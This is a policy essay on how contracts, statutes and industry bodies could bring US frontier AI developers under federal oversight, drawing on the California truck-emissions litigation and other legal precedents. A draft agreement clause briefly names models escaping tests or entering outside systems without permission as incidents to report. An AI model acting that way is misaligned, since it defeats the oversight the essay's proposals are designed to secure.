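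On August 11, Daimler, Volvo, PACCAR and International (formerly Navistar), which together make about 99% of American heavy trucks, sued CARB in federal court. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers Announces Victory in Challenge to Illegal "Clean Truck Partnership"* reports that the manufacturers settled his case by agreeing, without admitting liability, that the Partnership was void.

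Later that month, CARB retreated on one point by allowing makers to sell trucks certified to federal standards, but it reserved the right to enforce its own rules for those years if a court restored the waivers. On October 27, it sued the four companies in a state court for breach of contract. Climate Litigation Database's *California Air Resources Board v. Daimler Truck North America, LLC* lists the remedies CARB sought: an order making the companies perform or, failing that, the money it had spent relying on the deal, cancellation of the contract, and damages for bad faith.

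### What the judge blocked and what she refused

Judge Dena Coggins of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled four days later, on October 31, in *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025). The manufacturers had asked for a preliminary injunction, which stops conduct while a case continues. They had to show that they would probably suffer harm that a later judgment couldn't repair. If the balance of hardship tipped sharply in their favor, they needed to raise only "serious questions" on the law, a lower bar than showing that they would probably win.

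| What the manufacturers wanted blocked | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CARB's truck rules | Refused | They could sell trucks certified to federal standards, and any later penalty depended on several events that might never happen |
| CARB's guidance on certification | Refused | The August guidance had replaced the version they attacked and left the federal route open |
| Newsom's executive order | Refused | It only directed agencies toward future steps they might not take |
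| The Partnership | Granted | CARB had just sued to enforce it |

CARB argued that the agreement did the companies no harm because they had already announced that they would ignore it. Coggins thought this might have carried some weight before October 27, when CARB asked a state court to order compliance. After that, the harm was no longer speculative. CARB's suit also covered the 2036 rule, so CARB was trying to enforce at least one standard for which it had never had a waiver. If CARB had sued only for its costs, or left the 2036 rule out of the agreement, she might well have refused this request too.

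The injunction is narrower than the manufacturers' victory statements might suggest. Coggins found serious questions about whether federal law overrides the Partnership, but did not decide them. She also did not decide the free-speech claim, because she was already blocking the agreement. CARB can't ask the state court to make the manufacturers carry out the agreement, but it told FreightWaves, in *Judge blocks CARB's Clean Truck Partnership enforcement*, that it could still pursue the rest of its suit. Its costs would be hard to prove, since much of what it gave up was the strictness of its own rules.

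The case still had no final ruling in autumn 2026. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. California Air Resources Board*, the manufacturers and the federal government asked for judgment in April, and California did so in June. Chiem (2026), in *Feds Say Calif. 'Clean Trucks' Pact Usurps Emissions Rules*, reports that the federal government argued its case again on October 9.

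California won a related case in September, when a judge in Washington ordered the EPA to stop treating four other waivers as rules that Congress could cancel. The ruling supports California's view that Congress used the wrong procedure for the truck waivers. But California's case on the truck waivers is harder to make, because Congress has already passed those resolutions and the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing steps taken under it.

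### Promises that reach past the government's authority

The legal dispute in the truck case is whether the promise was a private undertaking or regulation. California can cite *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), in which the Supreme Court let passengers sue an airline over its frequent-flyer promises, although federal law barred states from regulating airline services, because the airline had taken on those duties itself. But the passengers, unlike California, weren't regulators. In *American Trucking Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2013), the city's port had made trucking companies sign agreements before they could enter. The Court struck down two of the terms because the city backed them with criminal penalties, which only a government can impose.

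Suppose a developer signed a promise to California to commission yearly outside audits whatever Congress decided, and Congress then overrode state audit rules. If the developer kept its promise, probably nobody would object. If it stopped the audits and California asked a court to enforce the promise, the developer would cite the Clean Truck Partnership case. California would be in a stronger position if it were buying the model. A state that licenses a model for its hospitals can usually insist on an audit of that model, because it is acting as a customer.

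### Agreements among competitors

The FTC separately investigated a second weakness in the Partnership, its possible conflict with antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually find competitors who agree to limit their sales in violation without further inquiry. Almost the whole heavy-truck industry had signed the same agreement, which capped sales of some diesel engines.

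States can restrict competition, and companies can lobby for restrictions together, but antitrust law protects both only within limits. In the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025), the agency gave three reasons why the Partnership probably fell outside them:

1. One manufacturer might try to enforce the limits against another, which would put a private company in the regulator's place.
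2. The companies had agreed to the limits even if CARB had no authority to impose them. FTC staff called this the "Dead Hand Provision".
3. California's voters had no obvious way to change the terms if trucks became too expensive.

The agency closed the case on August 12, 2025, after each company stated in writing that it would never enforce the agreement against a rival and would decide for itself what to sell. The companies also promised not to sign another agreement with a state that had either of the first two features. This arrangement with the agency was also a cooperation agreement, and it relies on reporting duties and the threat of a new investigation, with no fixed penalty.

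The third objection goes too far. Any agreement that binds a state's next government limits what voters can change, and companies have little reason to invest under an agreement that doesn't bind it. Having the agreement expire after five years would address much of the concern. The first two objections are stronger, and they suggest that a government should sign separately with each company, as CAISI does with its testing agreements. Six competitors did sign a single text in the Accord, though its terms cover controls and audits and do not limit what the companies release.

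Good intentions are a weak defense in US antitrust law. Ferguson (2025) wrote in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that environmental goals "can never justify unlawful collusion". He wrote partly as a supporter of Trump's energy policy, but the Supreme Court has treated safety goals similarly. In 1978 it struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association had defended as a way to prevent dangerous buildings. In 1969, carmakers settled a federal case accusing them of conspiring to slow the development of pollution controls.

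AI developers now face a claim of this type. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit filed on September 18 by four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed on September 12 to slow development, when the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google endorsed an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. They argue that a slower pace makes their subscriptions worth less, and they cite a July statement in which the labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

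The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. Courts don't infer one merely because rivals behave alike, and executives who publicly favor a slowdown have not necessarily agreed to one. The plaintiffs also have to show that a slowdown caused them a loss, which would require evidence that a company held back a product it would otherwise have released. If ten million people each paid $240 a year and a pact made the service 10% less valuable, the loss would be $240 million a year, which antitrust law would triple to $720 million.

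According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. The law protects such requests, even when rivals make them together. Amodei had seen the antitrust risk and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption to start work. He is right that each company can improve its own safety tests without one, but an agreement among companies on when to release models would be much riskier.

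The FTC is unlikely to help the companies. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption from antitrust law. Informal encouragement from other officials would not protect the companies either. In 1935 and 1936, major oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to keep prices from falling, and claimed that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940). It held that even if officials had "winked at" the buying programs "or tacitly approved them", only the procedure Congress had laid down could give immunity.

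Congress has laid down one that might suit AI safety. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets companies make "voluntary agreements" with antitrust protection:

1. The president, or an agency acting for him, finds a condition that may directly threaten national defense or preparedness for it.
2. An official calls the companies together, with public notice, and chairs the meetings. Someone keeps a full transcript.
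3. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, has to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose.
4. Companies that act within the agreement then have a defense against antitrust suits, and against some claims for breach of contract. The agreement lapses after five years unless the government renews it.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 so that suppliers of masks and other medical goods could coordinate during the pandemic. The procedure could also cover a common test for hacking ability, or a system for warning rivals about a new jailbreak. Amodei wrote that the government would not have to take part in the companies' discussions, but under section 708 an official would have to run them. A joint slowdown would be much harder to fit under this procedure. An administration that calls the danger a hoax is unlikely to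 find that the danger threatens national defense.

### Agreements signed under unlawful pressure

Regulators may press companies into agreements, and threatening to bring a case they honestly believe in does not make a settlement void. But the First Amendment limits this pressure when it is aimed at someone's speech.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator, had offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's and two other firms later signed consent orders promising not to provide certain insurance programs endorsed by the NRA, even lawful ones. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if the allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment by using her power over insurers to punish the group's advocacy, even though some of the policies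 had broken New York law.

An official may offer to drop a case over an AI developer's late incident reports if the developer reports on time and hires an auditor, but not on the condition that it stop funding a group that criticizes the administration. A demand that a model change its political answers would probably fail in court too, though courts have not settled how far those answers count as the developer's own speech. Anthropic has persuaded one court that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation was retaliation for the company's views.

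Winning on this ground may bring little relief. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was personally immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. People outside an agreement must also trace their injury to official pressure. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users could not show that the government, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause the removal of their posts.

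The truck makers raised a different speech claim about their promises not to challenge the rules or support anyone else's challenge. People can give up a right to sue in a settlement, and the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement in *Town of Newton v. Rumery* (1987) because Rumery had made it voluntarily and with a lawyer's advice. A promise not to help other litigants is easier to attack, since it also keeps arguments out of other people's cases. An AI agreement doesn't need either promise.

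### When a new government loses interest

The simplest way for an agreement to end is for the official who wanted it to leave, since no court has to find anything wrong with it. Prosecutors gave up Boeing's guilty plea after an election, and the FTC canceled its order against Rytr under a new chair. The truck case shows that a second government can also attack an agreement. California still supported the partnership, but the new federal administration revoked the waivers, ordered the truck makers to stop complying and joined their lawsuit.

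A president can therefore effectively end the Accord by ignoring it. The signers could keep their auditors, but nobody in government would ask to see the results. A contract is somewhat harder to undo because a successor has to break or renegotiate it.

### The Blue Eagle, 1933 to 1935

An agreement that rests on a statute can also lose its force if the statute does. The largest American example began in the summer of 1933, when about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed. The National Industrial Recovery Act let President Franklin Roosevelt approve "codes of fair competition" for each industry and make agreements with individual employers. Writing hundreds of codes would take months, so he first asked every employer to sign a short standard text called the President's Reemployment Agreement.

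A signer promised to cut the working week to about 35 hours in factories and 40 in shops and offices, to pay factory workers at least 40 cents an hour in most cases, and not to employ children under 16 in factories. In return it could display a blue eagle with the motto "We Do Our Part". More than two million employers signed within months. The main sanction was losing the eagle, which could drive away a shop's customers because the government asked shoppers to buy only where they saw it.

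The pledge was a stopgap until the government approved a code for each industry. Breaking a code was a crime, with a fine of up to $500 a day. The Schechter brothers, who ran a poultry slaughterhouse in Brooklyn, were convicted of breaking their industry's code. Among other things, they had let customers choose individual chickens and sold an unfit one.

In *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), a unanimous Supreme Court struck down the code system because Congress had given the president lawmaking power with almost no standard to guide him, and because the Schechters' local sales were outside Congress's power over interstate commerce. The Court also rejected the idea that the codes were merely cooperative, because they bound "equally those who assent and those who do not assent".

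The Court did not rule on the reemployment agreement, whose signers had at least agreed to its terms. But the eagle had no force without the law and the agency behind it, and the government retired it. Officials asked employers to keep up the standards voluntarily, but some lengthened hours or cut pay. For the next three years, workers without a union contract or a state law to protect them had few standards they could enforce. In 1938 Congress put a minimum wage, limits on hours and a ban on most child labor into the Fair Labor Standards Act, which the Court upheld in 1941.

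The Accord can't be struck down this way because it isn't based on a statute, but a licensing scheme for AI auditors could be. If Congress let the developers write their own binding standards and gave a commission no guidance for approving them, a challenger would cite *Schechter*. Courts have accepted much looser instructions from Congress since 1935, but Congress can lower the risk by stating what the standards must achieve and leaving the final decision to a public body.

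### What the government owes if it breaks its side

When the US government breaks a contract, the company normally gets only money, because the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large contract claims against the United States, generally can't order an agency to keep a promise. If the Commerce Department agreed not to restrict a model for a year and restricted it after six months, the developer could not use the contract to put the model back on sale and would have to fight the restriction under other laws.

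The government does have to pay for some broken promises. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy institutions to take over failing ones by letting them count an accounting asset toward their required capital. Congress stopped allowing this in 1989, which pushed several of the acquiring institutions into insolvency. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress could change the law but that the government had to pay for breaking its contracts. Collecting damages was slow. Glendale Federal, one of the plaintiffs, won $909 million at trial in 1999 but ended up with $381 million after appeals.

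A developer with a similar claim would have to show that the official had authority to make the promise. Courts also assume that the government has kept its power to regulate unless the contract unmistakably gives it up. And the government usually owes nothing for a general measure that happens to affect its contracts. A new export rule for every powerful model would probably count as general, while a letter aimed at one company looks more like an attempt to get out of a contract.

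Suppose the developer clears all of this, having lost $400 million in sales and spent $5 million giving the government early access. It might recover the lost profits if it can prove them with reasonable certainty, but forecasts for a new product are easy to attack. A claim for what it gave up is safer. In *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000), two companies had paid $156 million for drilling rights off North Carolina before Congress blocked the process for exploring there. They recovered the full amount without having to prove that they would have found oil.

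US law protects a developer's secrets better than its sales. A developer that hands over an unreleased model risks a leak that a refund can't repair. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorization commit a crime. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that if the government explicitly guarantees the confidentiality of a company's data and then discloses the data, the government may have taken property and owe compensation. A testing agreement should therefore contain an express promise of secrecy.

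Prosecutors' promises are the main exception to the rule about money. If a company has kept its side of a non-prosecution deal, a judge can hold the government to it. The shipping company Stolt-Nielsen admitted taking part in a cartel in 2003 in return for leniency. The next year, the Justice Department decided that the company had broken the deal, and later charged it. In 2007 a judge found that the company had kept its promises and dismissed the charges.

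States are harder to hold to a promise about future regulation. The Constitution forbids them to pass laws that impair contracts, but courts have long held that a state can't sign away its basic power to protect public health and safety. If CARB had imposed a new truck standard on two years' notice instead of four, the manufacturers might have recovered some money in a state court, but they would have struggled to block the standard with the contract alone. They could also have stopped keeping their own promises, since a serious breach by one side normally releases the other. Likewise, if a government seriously breached a testing agreement, the AI developer could stop sending models.

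## Could agreements place developers under a federal oversight body?

CARB could bargain with truck makers because it was already their regulator, and a manufacturer needs CARB's certificate to sell a truck in California. Frontier developers have no such regulator in the United States, and existing agencies have only some of the powers an oversight body would need. Agreements could supply more of those powers, but only if a public body can sign them, check compliance and act on a breach.

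### CAISI and the task force

CAISI is the obvious candidate because it already has testing agreements with five developers. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, so a later secretary could presumably close it. The House draft of June 2026 would have written CAISI into law and required the department to appoint a director. According to ArcaMax, though, its task would have been to develop "guidelines, best practices, and voluntary standards", which would have added little to its power.

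In October 2026 President Trump formed a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its 120-day review runs into early 2027. The task force can convene chief executives, and the Accord's dated commitments followed its December meeting with the signers. But a president can't give a task force powers over companies that Congress hasn't given to some agency, and Clayton's office coordinates intelligence agencies and doesn't regulate AI companies. The next president could also dissolve the task force on their first day in office.

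### The FRONTIER Act

The most complete proposal for a new body came from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write rules and license independent verification organizations. Developers' duties would increase with their size.

| Developer | Qualifies by | Main duties |
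|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also having over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register with the government |
| Very large | Also having over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Keep a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

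The yearly auditor checks whether a developer follows its framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework is good enough, which nobody does under the Accord. The verifier sends its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first.

The verifier applies a loose standard. A developer passes if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. A model with $50 billion of expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster could pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion. The developer also chooses and pays its verifier. But the under secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had flagged the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The bill sets no penalty for ignoring that advice, though the under secretary's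 rules might require some fixes.

The power to stop a model belongs to the secretary of commerce, who must consult the under secretary but can overrule them:

1. If the secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary can issue a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
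2. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing, where it sees the government's evidence and the government has to justify the order.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and renew it if a new finding supports that.
4. A federal court in Washington can set aside a final order. Before that, courts can hear only constitutional claims.

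Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could carry up to ten years in prison. A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The procedure is fairer than the June export order against Anthropic because it would have given the company the evidence and a hearing, but it might not have changed how long the restrictions lasted. They ended after 18 days, and a provisional order could also have ended before any judge ruled on its merits.

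*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, describes this procedure as the only way for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A president could still restrict one for another reason, such as its value to a foreign army, which is close to the reason Lutnick gave in his June letter.

The bill leaves two gaps. The government can see verifiers' reports and order new assessments, but it has no right to run its own tests on a model before release. The under secretary can raise the 10^26 threshold but never lower it. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing, so dangerous models could fall below the threshold.

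The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Obernolte told Saxena in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. The bill dies if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's rewrite would let stricter state laws stand and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

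### The Senate's proposals

The Senate has focused more on access to models. Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, introduced in July, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and require developers to give models to the National Security Agency (NSA). The bill covers any model that could be modified to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health (Mark Warner's office, 2026). Because it sets no computing threshold, developers cannot avoid coverage by staying below one, but they may not know whether they are covered.

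According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), the developer's main duty is to hand over the model's weights at least 21 days before release. A developer that doesn't must pay at least $100,000 a day while the model is available. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* that if the agency found a flaw, it could offer advice, but the government could not refuse the release or order a fix.

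A separate Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Board with access to AI models 45 days before release. Opponents blocked it on September 29, the day Trump and the six companies signed the Accord.

That same day, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. Semafor had called their bill the only viable option before 2027. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the bill would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. The negotiators were also debating a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable", which would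 have decided how much the bill required of developers.

| Proposal | Who would oversee developers | Power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under secretary and secretary of commerce | Audits, licensed verifiers, emergency halts | In House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | NSA and a new risk board | Access 21 days before release | Introduced in July |
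| AI Safety Board bill | A new board | Access 45 days before release | Blocked September 29 |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Secretary of commerce | Proof of precautions, government auditors | Talks stalled in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | Shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Introduced in July |
| Cantwell framework | NIST, with outside testers and auditors | Standards, and audits before release | An outline published October 7 |

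Senator Maria Cantwell's outline may matter more than its status suggests. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* noted that she could chair the Commerce Committee again if Democrats won the Senate, which they did.

### Contracts backed by existing powers

The administration could begin without Congress by having the Commerce Department sign a separate contract with each developer. Each developer would promise early access, incident reports and an outside audit. In return, the department could offer confidentiality, preference in federal purchasing, and 72 hours' notice before any export restriction, with a chance to fix the problem.

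The notice would have some value after June. If a developer sees a 3% chance each year of a sudden order costing it $1 billion, and expects the contract to cut that chance to 1%, it should accept terms costing up to $20 million a year. That amount would cover a serious audit but not many delayed releases.

Trump favors relying on existing law, which he said in September already gives the government adequate tools, according to Reuters. In August, five Democratic senators had complained about how his administration used those tools. They called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that it could push customers toward Chinese open-weight models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Published contracts would address part of that complaint.

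Other objections would remain. Export law concerns foreign access, so a developer could object that Commerce was using it to extract domestic safety terms. The contract's force would also depend on each president's willingness to threaten export orders. If the FRONTIER Act passed, its exclusivity clause would remove much of that threat, because officials could no longer use export orders against models they considered an imminent catastrophic risk.

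### An industry body on the nuclear model

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the public was frightened of every nuclear reactor. By December, the companies that ran the reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every operator of a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies' plants spends about two weeks at a site and grades it from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others.

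Much of the pressure to obey INPO comes from outside it. The federal nuclear regulator, the NRC, requires operators to carry about $1 billion of insurance for cleaning up their own sites. The industry's mutual insurer expects its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Federal law also makes each reactor's owner contribute up to roughly $160 million after a serious accident at anyone's plant, so every operator has a financial interest in how carefully the others run theirs.

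The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depends on the regulator. INPO criticized the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and the company's top executives left the following year.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. Neither caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid.

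An AI version would lack several of these supports. In 1979 most electric utilities had regional monopolies, so showing a control room to another company's engineer did them little competitive harm. A Google engineer inside OpenAI would see secrets worth billions. Rivals who jointly decided when a model was ready would also risk antitrust suits. A permanent professional staff could do the inspections instead, though executives might care less about its opinion than about their peers'. The Frontier Model Forum, which several developers founded in 2023, shares safety research but does not police its members.

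Congress could copy the insurance requirement. If every frontier developer had to carry $5 billion of cover for harm to others, insurers would want to know how it tested its models, and they could make membership in an inspecting body a condition of cover. But insurers have almost no record of past losses to help them set a price, so they might refuse to offer cover or exclude the worst disasters.

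### A short statute that makes agreements binding

Congress could also leave the details to negotiation and pass only what gives a signed agreement legal force. A few provisions would do it:

- The under secretary may sign safety agreements with frontier developers and must publish them, apart from trade secrets.
- A signed agreement has the force of an order, and a breach carries a daily penalty without proof of loss.
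- A developer with no agreement after six months must follow default rules.
- Agreements expire after five years, and a court can review the under secretary's decisions.

This approach combines the EPA's chemical-testing agreements with the fallback in Britain's medicine scheme. The default rules would determine how much a developer loses by refusing an agreement. If each day of delay costs a developer $2 million, a 45-day default access period costs $90 million per model, while an agreement with a 30-day period costs $60 million. The under secretary could then ask for other concessions, such as better audits, that cost the developer up to $30 million.

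The electric power industry is a precedent for moving from voluntary standards to federal oversight. It set up its own reliability council in 1968, after a large blackout, and for decades the council's standards were voluntary. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had violated the standards. In 2005 Congress made such standards enforceable, with federal approval and penalties of up to $1 million a day. The industry body still drafts them. The change took 37 years, which would be too slow for AI.

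The objection to this design is that private bargaining can produce weak terms, or different terms for companies with better connections. Publication and strict defaults help. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by writing most duties into law, but at 74 pages it gives opponents more to object to, and changing its deadlines would take another act of Congress.

### A draft agreement

The following terms would suit a contract between one developer and CAISI:

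1. **Access.** The developer gives CAISI each new model, including a version with reduced safeguards, 30 days before customers get it and 60 days before publishing its weights.
2. **Incidents.** The developer reports within 72 hours of having reason to believe that a model escaped a test, entered an outside system without permission or had its weights stolen.
3. **Audit.** CAISI assigns an auditor each year and pays it from a fund to which all signers contribute. The auditor can see whatever the developer's own safety staff can see.
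4. **Halt.** If a model exceeds an agreed danger score and its safeguards fail an agreed test, CAISI can delay its release for 30 days, and for longer after a hearing.
5. **Penalty.** Each day of breach costs $5 million for access or a halt and $2 million for reports or audits.
6. **Successors.** The terms bind anyone who buys the company. The developer may not sell a covered model unless the buyer signs too.

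NIST already has authority to sign the access clause for research, and the 30-day period is easy to check. The parties will disagree over what counts as a new model, since a developer could call a much stronger version an update. The agreement could define a new model as one that scores higher on an agreed test by a set amount. CAISI also needs to know that the model it tested is the one customers get. It could record a digital fingerprint of the model's files, which changes if anyone alters them, and have the auditor compare it with the released version.

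A promise to report incidents is hard to check, because an incident may leave no evidence outside the company. The 72-hour deadline, which the FRONTIER Act also uses, starts only when the developer learns enough about an incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. The clause should therefore require logs of what agents do during tests. It should also cover escapes that harm nobody, as the Act does. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, lists four triggers for a report, three of which require no harm. The Hugging Face break-in, which California's definition missed, would probably have counted as a "loss of control" under the Act.

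It is important that the audit clause has CAISI assign the auditor, so the developer can't dismiss one for reporting bad news. CAISI can also recheck a sample of the auditor's work, as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Signers should pay several years' contributions in advance so that the funding outlasts one administration. The auditor should have to send its report to Congress even if CAISI loses interest.

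The halt clause is the hardest to support without legislation. A developer can promise to delay a release, but a judge may not act in time if it breaks the promise. The nearest substitute is a promise that the developer's own board committee will stop the release when a model fails the agreed test. OpenAI's committee already has that power but no duty to use it. An auditor can at least verify and report a failed test.

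The penalty has to exceed what a developer gains from a breach. Suppose a model earns $20 million a day, and a quarter of that is extra profit if the developer releases it 30 days early. The developer gains $150 million, which equals a penalty of $5 million a day for 30 days, so the daily penalty should be somewhat higher. Penalties for hiding incidents need a larger margin because some incidents are never discovered. If only one in four comes to light, a developer that saves $10 million by hiding one should face a penalty above $40 million, or more than 20 days at $2 million a day. Courts would probably not enforce penalties this large in an ordinary contract.

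The successor clause is weakest when a developer sells only a model's weights, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. The Act's emergency orders bind successors and extend to models derived from a restricted one. But its ordinary duties apply to companies that have trained a frontier model, so they might not cover a buyer that has never trained one.

| Clause | Contracts under existing powers | Industry body backed by insurers | Short statute |
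|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes, as CAISI's agreements show | Poorly, since rivals would see unreleased models | Yes |
| Incidents | Yes, with little sanction | Yes, and useful for spreading lessons | Yes |
| Audit | Yes, most easily for companies that sell to the government | Yes, if insurers insist | Yes |
| Halt | Only through the developer's own board | No; INPO relies on the NRC for this | Yes, with a hearing and court review |
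| Penalty | Only a reasonable estimate of the loss | Higher premiums or lost cover | Yes |
| Successors | Whole companies, and buyers that sign | Buyers that need the cover | Yes |

The administration could put the first three clauses into contracts now. They would still help if Congress acted later, because the under secretary would inherit tested definitions and a list of auditors.

### Non-signers, foreign labs and open weights

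Under contracts alone, a company that refuses to sign has no obligations. It loses the promised notice and perhaps some federal sales, which may matter little to a company with few government customers. An industry body has authority only over companies that need its approval to get insurance. Of the three, only the short statute imposes rules on companies that don't sign, through the defaults.

Foreign labs can be covered if they do business in the United States. The FRONTIER Act applies to any entity operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", so a Chinese lab with American customers would owe incident reports. Collecting a fine from the lab would be difficult. The government could put more pressure on it through the American companies it depends on, because an emergency order also binds anyone who knows of the order and works with the developer. A cloud provider hosting the lab's service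 under contract would have to stop.

The same order would have much less effect on an open-weight model. An American startup that downloaded the files a year earlier may not be working with the lab, so the order might not bind it, even though the Act extends orders to modified versions of a restricted model. Copies would also remain on computers around the world. Nearly all useful control is possible only before publication, which is why the draft agreement doubles the access period for open weights. The FRONTIER Act treats releasing an existing model's weights as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report but no waiting period.

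If only American developers face a 60-day wait, some users will move to foreign open models that face none, as the five senators feared when they criticized the administration's secrecy. This drawback is a better reason to make tests short and predictable than to eliminate testing. CAISI can at least study those foreign models too, as it did with GLM-5.2.

### Who wants what

Twenty organizations, from Consumer Reports to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders on September 16. In the letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), they asked for mandatory standards set by the government, "not AI companies", compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require the audits. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks,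 but developers would still write the frameworks, and the bill would block new state duties. Trahan's rewrite would give states the freedom the letter asks for.

Some campaigners think oversight is not enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that a group called Irreplaceable has begun a seven-figure campaign for a halt to all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws.

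The companies have said governments should help supervise development, but AP notes that it is unclear how much oversight they would accept. Amodei has urged Congress to require developers to disclose their testing methods and publish their plans for reducing risk, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Those requirements are much weaker than giving an agency the power to hold back a model. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure and outside auditing already had support from large developers and safety advocates.

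Opponents of federal vetting worry about exposing secrets as well as about delay. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a tech industry group that supported the effort in general, told ArcaMax that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets. The July bill addresses part of this concern by letting developers impose security rules on auditors and by exempting verifiers' reports from public-records requests. It has no similar protection against political misuse. The president can fire at will the secretary, who would decide on emergency orders and appoint the under secretary. An independent commission would offer more protection, though courts have been giving presidents more control over such commissions too.

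The November elections improved the odds of legislation without making it likely. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 House members, by the count of Lau and colleagues. Ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so they would need at least four Republicans. That looks reachable, since Cruz told WFTV that he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would take 67 senators and, with everyone voting, 290 representatives. Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans, which looks out of reach unless an accident changes many minds.

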